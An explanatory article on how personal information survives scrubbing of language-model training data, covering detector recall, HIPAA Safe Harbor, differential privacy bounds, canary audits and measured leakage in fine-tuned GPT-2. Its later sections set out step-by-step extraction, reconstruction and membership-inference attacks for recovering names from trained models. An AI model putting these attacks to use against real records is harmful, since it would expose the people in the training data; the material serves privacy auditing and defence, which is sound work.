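# Personal information left in language models after their training data has been sanitised

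## What sanitisation removes from training text and what it leaves

Much of the text used to train large language models is about identifiable people, including e-mails, court judgments, medical notes and forum posts. Many developers therefore process the text before training to remove personal information, a step called sanitisation. The most common form is scrubbing, in which software detects identifiers and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. An outsider may still be able to learn something about the people in the text from the trained model, and this is called the residual risk.

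Privacy researchers sort identifiers into two classes. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a rare diagnosis or a home town, does so only when combined with other details.

### How a model learns from a record

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual token becomes a little more probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. That product is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood:

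log p(w₁ … wₙ) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, and the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that product, about −6.9. If further training raises the last probability to 0.8, the log-likelihood increases to about −3.2.

Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training uses a very large general collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised set, such as one hospital's notes. In supervised fine-tuning, each record has an input and a target reply. Only the reply's tokens count towards the training objective, though the input still affects how the model predicts them.

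Log-likelihood can rise because the model has learned how clinic notes generally read, or because it has memorised details of particular training records. To tell these apart, an auditor can compare the model with a reference model, a similar model trained without the record. The auditor can also plant canaries, which are invented secrets, in the training data and later measure their leakage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used four-digit codes in e-mails as canaries.

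Membership inference is a narrower test of whether a record was in the training data at all. The auditor computes a score for each record, for instance from its log-likelihood, and expects records that were in the data (members) to score higher than those that were not. For example, four members might score 9, 6, 5 and 2, and four non-members 7, 4, 3 and 1. The member has the higher score in 11 of the 16 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC, which is the chance that a random member ranks above a random non-member, is 11/16, or 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

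To measure the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, the auditor first chooses how many false alarms to tolerate. If the auditor allows one among the four non-members (a false-positive rate of 25%), the threshold can be just above 4, and the test catches three of the four members. If the auditor allows none, the threshold must be above 7, and the test catches one.

Real audits use far more records and often fix the false-positive rate at 1%. The two measures can then give very different impressions. A test that identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.525, barely above the 0.5 for guessing, even though the people in that 5% are completely exposed. Its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is about 6%, six times the rate for guessing.

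### Three things called embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents something, and work on leakage uses the word for three different objects.

The model's table of word vectors holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that list is the same in every sentence. Hidden states are the lists that the model computes for each token as the text passes through its layers, so they depend on the surrounding words. For example, in Privacy Filter, a small identifier detector from OpenAI (2026), each token enters as 640 numbers from the table, and eight blocks in turn transform that list into new lists of the same length. Text-embedding models output one list for a whole passage, and organisations store these lists in databases to search documents by meaning.

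An attacker needs a copy of the model to read the table, must run the model and record its internals to read hidden states, and needs only a copy of the database to read stored vectors. The passages encoded in stored vectors may never have been training text, so scrubbing a training set does not protect them.

### Scrubbing one sentence

Consider an invented line from a clinic's records: "Marta Oyelaran, the falconer at Dunmoor Castle, rang the clinic from 01632 960147 on 3 May about her Fabry disease." (Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder.)

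The scrubber first uses named entity recognition, in which a trained model or a set of rules tags stretches of text by type. Here it should tag a person, a place, a phone number and a date. The scrubber then replaces each tagged stretch in one of three ways.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Mask | XXXX, the falconer at XXXX, rang the clinic from XXXX on XXXX about her Fabry disease. |
| Label | NAME, the falconer at PLACE, rang the clinic from PHONE on DATE about her Fabry disease. |
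| Substitute | Ellen Brandt, the falconer at Ashgill Tower, rang the clinic from 01632 960982 on 14 May about her Fabry disease. |

The occupation and the diagnosis come through all three treatments, because neither belongs to a class that the tagger looks for.

Masking destroys the most information, which is why Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) chose it for their experiments in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, accepting some loss of usefulness. Labels keep the type of information that was removed. Substitution is a form of pseudonymisation, which replaces identifiers with invented but realistic or consistent ones. If "Ellen Brandt" replaces Marta's name in every note, a model can still learn how one patient's illness developed. An attacker can learn this too, and Lukas and colleagues point out that somebody who sees the same pseudonym in many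 sentences can combine the details around it until they fit one person. One advantage of realistic substitutes over blanks is that a real name the tagger missed does not stand out among them.

*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDeID, a system built at Antwerp that shifts all of a patient's exact dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between events. Vague dates stay vague, so a ten-day shift turns "May 2023" into "May/June 2023". When the system had to find the dates and ages itself, 3.4% of them in hospital notes and 6.0% in primary-care notes did not come out as intended.

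Deduplication often appears alongside these methods, but it removes only repeated copies of a record and leaves every identifier in the remaining copy. It helps because repetition strengthens memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary became easier to recover the more often it appeared in training, up to a ceiling. Record-level deduplication cannot detect a fact that recurs in different wording. Lukas and colleagues describe a home address that circulates within a group of e-mail users. The messages containing it could all differ, so all of them could remain in the training text.

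### The Safe Harbor list

For medical text in the United States, the best-known definition of what to remove comes from the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule's text, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, offers two ways to de-identify a record. In one, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small. The other, known as Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

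- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postal code where that area holds more than 20,000 people
- dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and e-mail addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan and account numbers
- certificate or licence numbers, vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
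- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation not actually know that what remains could identify somebody. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the examples of a patient whose recorded occupation is "former president of the State University" and a birth of so many children at once that the press reported it. Under the list, Marta's clinic would have to remove her name, the castle, the phone number, and the day and month, but it could keep her diagnosis. Whether it must also remove "falconer" depends on how many falconers there are and whether the clinic realises that the word could identify her.

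Under the same guidance, Safe Harbor does not require the removal of doctors' names, and a stray "Newark, NJ" in an intake note may remain if nobody can tell what it refers to. HHS states that the risk after either method is very small but "not zero".

### What current detectors miss

All of this depends on the tagger. Researchers rate taggers by recall, the share of real identifiers that the tagger finds, and by precision, the share of its detections that are real identifiers. Low precision means that useful text is removed, and low recall means that identifiers stay in the training text. For clinical notes, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives a recall of about 95% as the practical benchmark. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston,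 in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Even a tagger with 95% recall would miss about 266 of them, an average of between two and three per note.

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, misses more personal information when the surrounding text gives no clue to what an item is. The tool is free to download, runs on a laptop and labels every token in one pass, using eight categories: people, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is intended for uses that include preparing text for model training, and OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. Its recall is 98% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual benchmark, but was lower in a separate OpenAI stress test on short English examples. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the item, recall was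 86%. Without a clue, recall was 58% overall and 32% for phone numbers. OpenAI warns in the model card against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymisation.

Results vary much more in outside tests on clinical notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared open tools with a combination of fixed rules, a clinical tagger and a locally run language model.

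| Text | Detector | Recall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nursing notes | Combined system | 98.9% | Burkin |
| | Stanford/Penn clinical tagger | 96.1% | |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter, untuned | 32.9% | |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Combined system | 95.3% | Burkin |
| | Stanford/Penn clinical tagger | 73.8% | |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter, untuned | 28.8% | |
| Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 96.0% | Palacios and colleagues |
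| | OpenMed clinical tagger | 80.1% | |
| | Stanford TiDE, without its list of patients' details | 75.9% | |
| Dutch hospital notes | MedDeID, trained at that hospital | 98.9% | Hellemans and colleagues |
| | OpenAI's detector | 72.1% | |
| Dutch primary-care notes | MedDeID, trained at the hospital | 87.0% | Hellemans and colleagues |

Hellemans and colleagues count characters, while the other two studies count whole identifiers, so the safest comparisons are within one set of notes. Burkin's corpora also contain realistic surrogates in place of the original identifiers. Privacy Filter probably does poorly partly because its categories are much narrower than Safe Harbor's: they cover dates that identify a private person and don't include hospital names. A developer who runs the tool with its default settings and trains on the output still trains on the identifiers it missed.

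High recall also brings false positives. Burkin's combined system missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes, but nearly half of the items it flagged there were not identifiers.

Recall often falls on unfamiliar text, as MedDeID's did between hospital and primary care. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the recall of Presidio, Microsoft's widely used scrubber, fell from 89% on familiar text to 78% on unfamiliar text, while its precision hardly changed. A developer who spot-checks only what the tool removed would therefore not notice that it was missing more personal information.

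Sanitisation tools also miss some types of information more than others. Regular formats are easy to catch. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio caught every e-mail address but often missed locations. The details that could hurt people most are harder to catch. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark in 25 languages with a high-sensitivity class that includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of that class, Privacy Filter 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. According to HHS, data that keeps initials or those last four digits does not meet Safe Harbor.

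A single missed identifier is enough to expose a person, and tools do worse when judged by document. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), every existing tool left at least one identifier in more than half of the documents in its language. Privacy Filter left at least one in 33% of the British documents even when only the types it supports were counted.

### Identifiers that the answer key misses too

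All of these figures depend on a gold standard, a set of labels, usually made by human annotators, that is treated as correct. If the annotators and the tool both miss an identifier, the undetected miss does not lower recall.

In a study by Palacios and colleagues, language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each as an error. Many were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the name of a building and codes for operating rooms. An expert reviewed 49 of these items in context and judged every one to be a real identifier. Marking the same terms wherever they occurred in ten notes added 227 identifiers, and on those notes the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a standard prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The researchers had picked the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, so recall on the other ninety may not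 fall by a similar amount. Still, a reported recall of 97% can be more than 12 percentage points too high when annotators miss identifiers.

Synthetic benchmarks also contain labelling errors. When OpenAI reviewed Privacy Filter's apparent false alarms on PII-Masking-300k, a reasoning model classed about 10,000 of them as identifiers that the benchmark had failed to label, and human reviewers agreed in all 100 cases they checked. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two other benchmarks and found both missing labels and labels that the text didn't support. One benchmark didn't separately label IP addresses inside web addresses, and the other labelled strings as passport numbers when nothing in the sentence suggested a passport.

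A tagger's omissions affect audits of trained models as well as scrubbing. Auditors need a list of identifiers to look for, and often make it by running a tagger over the training text, as Lukas and colleagues did because labelled personal data is hard to obtain. Such an audit will not test for identifiers the tagger missed. If the developer scrubbed with the same tagger, those identifiers are the ones left in the training data.

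### Four routes by which information survives

The simplest way for personal information to survive sanitisation is for the scrubber to miss a name or number, which the model then trains on like any other text. Inconsistent scrubbing may be worse than none. In their fine-tuning experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model memorised a code very little when the code also appeared in the input, because the model could copy it from there. When the code was redacted from the input but left in the target reply, the model had to learn it, and later recall could become reliable. A scrubber that removes a patient's number from the question but misses it in the answer would create the same condition.

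Even a perfect tagger leaves indirect identifiers in the text, as in the case of the falconer with Fabry disease. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. Safe Harbor breaks up that combination, but free text contains many other identifying combinations, and researchers have re-identified people from redacted notes.

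Training on a record also tends to raise the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the record's wording, even if the record contains nothing identifying. Somebody who already holds the record can test for this to infer whether it was in the training set. Membership in the set may itself be sensitive. If every note in the training set came from a cancer patient, showing that a person's note was among them reveals the diagnosis. Differential privacy, unlike scrubbing, is designed to prevent this, because it mathematically guarantees that no single record can change the trained model by more than a set amount.

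The last route is through earlier training stages. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on carefully scrubbed notes normally starts with one that somebody else pre-trained on web text, and scrubbing the notes does not remove names and addresses that the model had already memorised. The same identifiers can also appear in both the web text and the notes. Burkin points out that a public software package contains the list of identifiers (surrogates, in this case) from the nursing notes used in his tests, so a model trained on web data may already have been trained on them. When a fine-tuned model outputs a name, an auditor therefore has to establish which training stage it came from before blaming the scrubber.

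## What can be proved about leakage from a trained model

Researchers have to define a successful attack before they can prove anything about leakage, and they do so with games between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws training records at random from some source of text, trains a model on them and sets a task, which the attacker tries to solve by querying the model. For some training methods, researchers can prove an upper limit on the attacker's probability of success.

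### Four games

In the versions by Lukas and colleagues, the attacker knows how the challenger trained the model and what kind of text the records are. The attacker also sees the probability of every possible next token for any prompt. The games differ in what else the attacker receives.

| Game | What the attacker receives | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The number of distinct identifiers in the training data | List as many of them as possible |
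| Reconstruction | A scrubbed training sentence | Fill one of the gaps |
| Candidate inference | A scrubbed training sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one | Pick the right one |
| Membership inference | A complete sentence | Decide whether it was in the training data |

In the extraction game, the attacker may list only as many identifiers as the data contains, and the score is the share of the real identifiers that appear on the list. An attacker could guess some of them without the model, so Lukas and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the score minus the best score possible without the model. Their experiments approximate this advantage by leaving out identifiers that the model could already produce before fine-tuning. This also excludes identifiers that the surrounding text gives away, as when a greeting to a blanked-out name is followed by a compliment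 on the homepage johndoe.com.

A model may have memorised an identifier but output it only after one particular prompt. An attacker in the extraction game is unlikely to find that prompt, whereas an attacker in the reconstruction game is given it. All four scores are averages, so, as with AUC, a score can be low even when a few people are fully exposed.

An attacker can turn a successful candidate-inference attack into a membership attack. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the sentence about Marta Oyelaran, the falconer, was in the training data. They blank out her name, run the attack with her name and 99 others drawn at random as the candidates, and answer "member" if the attack picks Marta. If the attack picks the right name in 60% of training sentences, this test identifies 60% of members. On a sentence that was not in the training data, it should pick the right name only about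 1% of the time, unless the rest of the sentence reveals the name.

Going the other way, from a membership test to recovering a missing name, is harder. A membership test can add up small increases in log-likelihood over a whole sentence. If training raised the log-likelihood of a 25-token sentence by 0.2 per token, the total is 5, which is a strong signal. To find the missing name, the attacker would have to insert each candidate and compare the membership scores, but the versions differ only in the two or three tokens of the name. So the test must be sensitive enough to detect memorisation of those few tokens and their effect on the tokens that follow.

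Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a similar gap between membership inference and extraction. For some of their models, a membership test scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, but prompting them with the start of a training passage never produced the rest.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can achieve, whatever method the attacker uses. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

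Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means one record can change the result less. The δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Lukas and colleagues set to one divided by the number of training records. Anything computed from the model, including its replies, has the same guarantee.

The usual way to achieve this is a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, it computes how each record in the batch would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The size limit restricts how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains.

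The limit on membership tests follows directly from the definition. Let D contain Marta's note and let D′ be the same data without it. A membership test looks at a trained model and answers "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models for which it answers "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

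A second limit comes from swapping D and D′ and applying the definition to the answer "non-member":

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the stricter of the two gives these caps:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 7.4% of the records that were in the training data, however much the attacker knows about the other records. At ε = 8, the guarantee puts practically no limit on the share a test can catch. Lukas and colleagues report that ε = 8 is close to values Apple and Google have used in products, and that their own models trained at ε = 8 leaked far less than models trained without differential privacy.

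Part of the explanation is that a single pair of ε and δ can describe noisy training quite loosely. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a version called Gaussian differential privacy, which has one parameter, μ (mu). It requires that detecting a record's presence be at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the standard conversion, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x:

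δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 1.67. If a training procedure meets that Gaussian guarantee, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can have a true-positive rate of at most about 25%. A developer who reports only "ε = 8" may be understating the protection, but a reader cannot assume the 25% limit unless the developer has proved the Gaussian guarantee.

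### Facts that appear in several records

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record. If a fact about Marta appears in k records, removing it takes k steps, and the inequality applies at each step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

The guarantee for a group of k records is about kε. A model trained at ε = 0.5 has a cap of 1.6% for a fact in one record and 7.4% for a fact in four. For a fact in 16 records, the effective ε is 8 and there is practically no cap. These figures leave out δ, which also grows and, at ε = 0.5, becomes almost ten times as large with only four records.

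A privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. The guarantee for Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), with ε of at most 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeats of a sequence as separate records. Other developers count everything one user contributed as a single record, which protects somebody who repeats the same fact in fifty e-mails. This definition does not help if fifty people each mention the fact once.

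Lukas and colleagues distinguish between protecting the people who contribute a text and protecting the people it is about. Suppose several colleagues write to each other that Jane Doe has cancer. User-level differential privacy hides whether any one of them contributed e-mails, but the model may still learn the diagnosis from all of their e-mails together, even if Jane wrote none of them. Protecting the contributors often protects the subjects as well, because people do not usually share sensitive facts widely. A developer could also seek a guarantee that covers whole groups, but rarely knows how large the groups are, and assuming the worst case would add so much noise that the model would be much less useful.

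### Canaries and lower bounds

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on ε. An audit gives a lower bound, by attacking the model and working out how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it did. If the lower bound is above the upper one, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

Most such audits use canaries, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced to measure memorisation. They inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a set of financial news articles, trained a small model and ranked all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them. They defined the canary's exposure as

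exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The inserted number ranked first, so it had the maximum exposure, about 30. A canary that the model has not memorised has a median exposure of 1. The maximum depends on the number of candidates. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), a canary that ranks first among a million scores 19.93.

A high rank does not mean that the model will output the secret. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the most likely first digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. Extraction can be easy with a longer prompt. When they added one sentence containing a social security number to the same articles, a model with about 600,000 parameters completed the number correctly when given its first three digits. Training for too long did not cause this. In a related test, exposure peaked when the model did best on unseen text.

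Scale made a large difference. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in e-mails, by inserting canaries into its training data, which contained about a billion word sequences. A canary inserted once had negligible exposure. One inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which ranks it in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates but still far from being a likely output.

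Exposure measures memorisation but does not bound ε. To get a bound, an auditor rearranges the inequality for membership tests, again ignoring δ:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor trains a model 500 times with a canary and 500 times without, and the test classifies the canary as a member in 250 of the first group and 5 of the second. The true-positive rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 1%, which gives ε ≥ 3.9. Because the false-positive rate is based on only five cases, the auditor should use the lower 97.5% confidence limit for the true-positive rate and the upper 97.5% limit for the false-positive rate, which reduces the bound to about 3.0.

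Nobody trains a large language model 1,000 times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to do it with one run:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The auditor trains the model once and gives every canary a score, for instance from its log-likelihood.
3. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
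4. If δ is negligible, each guess about an ε-differentially private model is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). That is 50% for ε = 0, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. The number of correct guesses therefore gives a lower bound on ε.

With this method and access to the model's parameters throughout training, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a proved upper bound of 4. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), the method gives a lower bound below the true ε even for simple Gaussian noise with every setting carefully tuned. The gap between 1.8 and 4 therefore does not show that the proved bound was too high.

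The number of guesses also limits how large an ε an audit can show. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, made 100 guesses per audit. Even if all 100 are correct, such an audit cannot show with 99% confidence that ε is above 2.99.

Panda and colleagues applied the one-run method to language models and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of canary. Their canaries were ordinary passages with a secret token at the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, a membership test on one small model trained without differential privacy detected 4.2% of the canaries when the secret was a random token and 49.6% when it was a new token that appeared nowhere else in the data.

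They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a proved ε of 4. On one dataset, the audited lower bound on ε ranged from 0 to 1.29 depending on the canary. When the model saw each canary only about once, the audit detected no leakage even with the new tokens. An audited ε near zero can therefore mean that the model leaks very little or that the canaries were weak.

The best canary also depends on which attack the auditor is testing. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write fake e-mails at various temperatures (a higher temperature makes the output more random) and planted them in the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's e-mails. The more random e-mails were easier to detect in a membership test, but the more natural ones were easier to reconstruct. Real names and addresses probably resemble the natural e-mails more than random text. Because the e-mails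 were invented, the researchers could plant each one up to 30 times without exposing anybody, which tests how well a model protects a secret shared by a small group.

The same study also tested the common precaution of keeping the fine-tuned model private and publishing only text it generates. The researchers trained a second model on 100,000 generated e-mails and attacked that one. They could still detect canaries from the original training data and reconstruct some of them, though less well than with access to the first model. Those models were trained without differential privacy. If the first model is trained with differential privacy, the text it generates has the same guarantee.

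Applying canary results to real records is risky. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries planted twice had clearly raised exposure when other canaries in the same data appeared up to 64 times, but exposure fell to the level of guessing when every canary appeared only twice. A canary planted late in training could leave a stronger trace than one repeated more often but earlier.

Auditors of an already trained model may find usable canaries in its training data. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses random strings that occur naturally in web text, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of similar strings that were not in the data and compare the two groups without retraining the model.

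### Why some memorisation helps accuracy

Developers could in principle train every model with a very small ε, but the models would then be less accurate on rare cases. The best-known argument for this is in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Real data has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of case appear only once or twice. A learning algorithm with one example of a kind of case cannot determine whether it is an error or the only sample of something that will come up again. If the algorithm ignores all such examples, it will do badly on the real ones later. If these rare kinds together make up a substantial share of future cases, the most accurate algorithm has to fit its single examples closely, which is a form of memorisation.

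Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, and 500 of them each describe a disorder that appears in no other note. If future patients have these disorders at the same rate, a model that learned nothing from single notes would be unprepared for 5% of those patients.

Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. Let S now be the set of models that handle a case of Fabry disease correctly, and suppose that a model trained without the only Fabry note has a 5% chance of being in S. At ε = 1, adding the note can raise that chance to 14% at most, so the inequality that protects Marta also prevents the model from learning much from her case.

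This argument applies to details that help with future cases. A random phone number helps with none, so the argument does not justify memorising it. Carlini and colleagues trained a model with two different settings and reached nearly the same accuracy, but one version memorised a random canary far more strongly than the other. At least some memorisation can therefore be avoided with little loss of accuracy. Notes like Marta's are a harder problem, because her rare diagnosis makes the record both useful for training and easy to trace to her.

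### How much a model can store

A model's size also limits memorisation. Morris and colleagues prove that the sum of the information a model holds about each training record cannot exceed the information in the model itself. For a model that stores each parameter in 16 bits, this sum is at most 16 bits per parameter.

The amount that models store in practice seems to be much lower. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They measured memorisation as the reduction in the number of bits needed to encode the sequences when the trained model was available. As they added data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters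 from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures are the amounts that trained models stored in experiments, so models trained with a better method might store more. The figures also vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter with a similar test on random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives it one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens, so it cannot memorise most of its training text. However, a random ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, and the same capacity could hold about 870 million of them. We therefore can't tell from a limit on total capacity whose details are stored.

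The same is true of their prediction for membership tests. They fitted a formula that relates a test's success to the ratio of model capacity to data, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Most predictions were close, though one missed by nine percentage points. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the formula predicts that a simple test on the average passage does no better than guessing. Because this prediction is for the average passage, it does not rule out success on unusual records. It also does not cover a person whose details appear many times, because the researchers had removed all duplicates.

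### Why scrubbing has no comparable guarantee

Scrubbing can perfectly protect a name that it removes. If two versions of a note differ only in the patient's name, and the scrubber replaces the name with the same placeholder in both, the training text is identical. The trained model therefore cannot depend on which name was there. In effect, ε is zero for that name, as long as it appears nowhere else in the training data. This guarantee requires the tagger to find the name every time, which nobody can prove for new text.

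There is no guarantee for the text that remains. Suppose a developer fixes the random choices in training, so that the same data always produces the same model. Training with Marta's scrubbed note gives model A, and training without it gives a slightly different model B. Let S contain only model A. The probability that training produces model A is 1 with the note and 0 without it, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this holds only if δ is 1, which means no protection. Ordinary training involves random choices that may make the two cases harder to tell apart, but developers don't set them to achieve a known level of privacy.

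Scrubbing and differential privacy can make up for each other's weaknesses. If an address appears in fifty messages, a scrubber that catches it every time removes it completely, while the differential privacy guarantee for fifty records may be worthless. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a name that the scrubber missed once. Lukas and colleagues recommend using both. If a developer has only scrubbed the data, a canary audit can still show that the model leaks at least a certain amount, but there is no proved upper bound, and a stronger attack might reveal much more.

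## Experiments that train the same model with and without scrubbing

No one has proved a limit on what a model trained on scrubbed text can leak, so researchers measure the leakage by experiment. They train one copy of a model on the original text and another on the scrubbed text, then run the same attacks on both. Lukas and colleagues were the first to do this for scrubbing and differential privacy together.

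The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on three collections of real text: facts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, Enron e-mails, and Yelp reviews of dentists, psychoanalysts and other health services. About 24% of the court records, 81% of the e-mails and 55% of the reviews contain a person's name. On average, each name appears about five times in the court records and the reviews, and about twelve times in the e-mails.

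The researchers trained models in four ways: with no defence, with differential privacy (ε = 8), on scrubbed text, and with both defences. Their scrubber combined two taggers, Flair and Presidio, and replaced anything in 21 classes with the same mask. These classes included names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, but also languages, sums of money, percentages and ordinary numbers, so the researchers aimed to remove much more than Safe Harbor requires.

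### How the attacks work

For extraction, the attacker lets the model write freely and collects the names it produces:

1. The attacker sends 15,000 requests with an empty prompt. The model replies to each with 256 tokens, choosing every token at random from the 40 most probable ones.
2. A tagger marks the names in the resulting text, about 4 million tokens in all.
3. The attacker discards any name that the original GPT-2 also produced in a sample of about 13 million tokens, because the model may have known it before fine-tuning.
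4. The researchers compare the remaining names with those in the training data.

In reconstruction, the attacker has a scrubbed sentence and wants to fill one gap. An older attack gives the model the text before the gap and takes the most probable continuation. This wastes the text after the gap, since GPT-2 reads only from left to right. In the sentence about Marta Oyelaran the name comes first, so the older attack would have nothing to work with. Lukas and colleagues use the whole sentence:

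1. A public model that reads in both directions fills any other gaps with plausible guesses.
2. The fine-tuned model continues the text before the target gap many times, which gives the attacker up to 64 candidate names.
3. The attacker inserts each candidate into the full sentence and picks the one that gives the sentence the highest probability.

On the court cases, this attack found the right name 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the older one. Candidate inference is much easier because the attacker already has a list of 100 names that includes the right one, and so can skip the second step. In the Enron e-mails, the reconstruction attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates, but the model often failed to generate it.

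For membership inference, the attacker trains reference models on other text from the same source. If the target model predicts a sentence much better than the reference models do, the sentence was probably in the target's training data.

### Results for the court cases

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about unseen text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

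| | Undefended | Differential privacy | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: training names recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: recovered names that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: right name | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate inference: right name out of 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference: AUC | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
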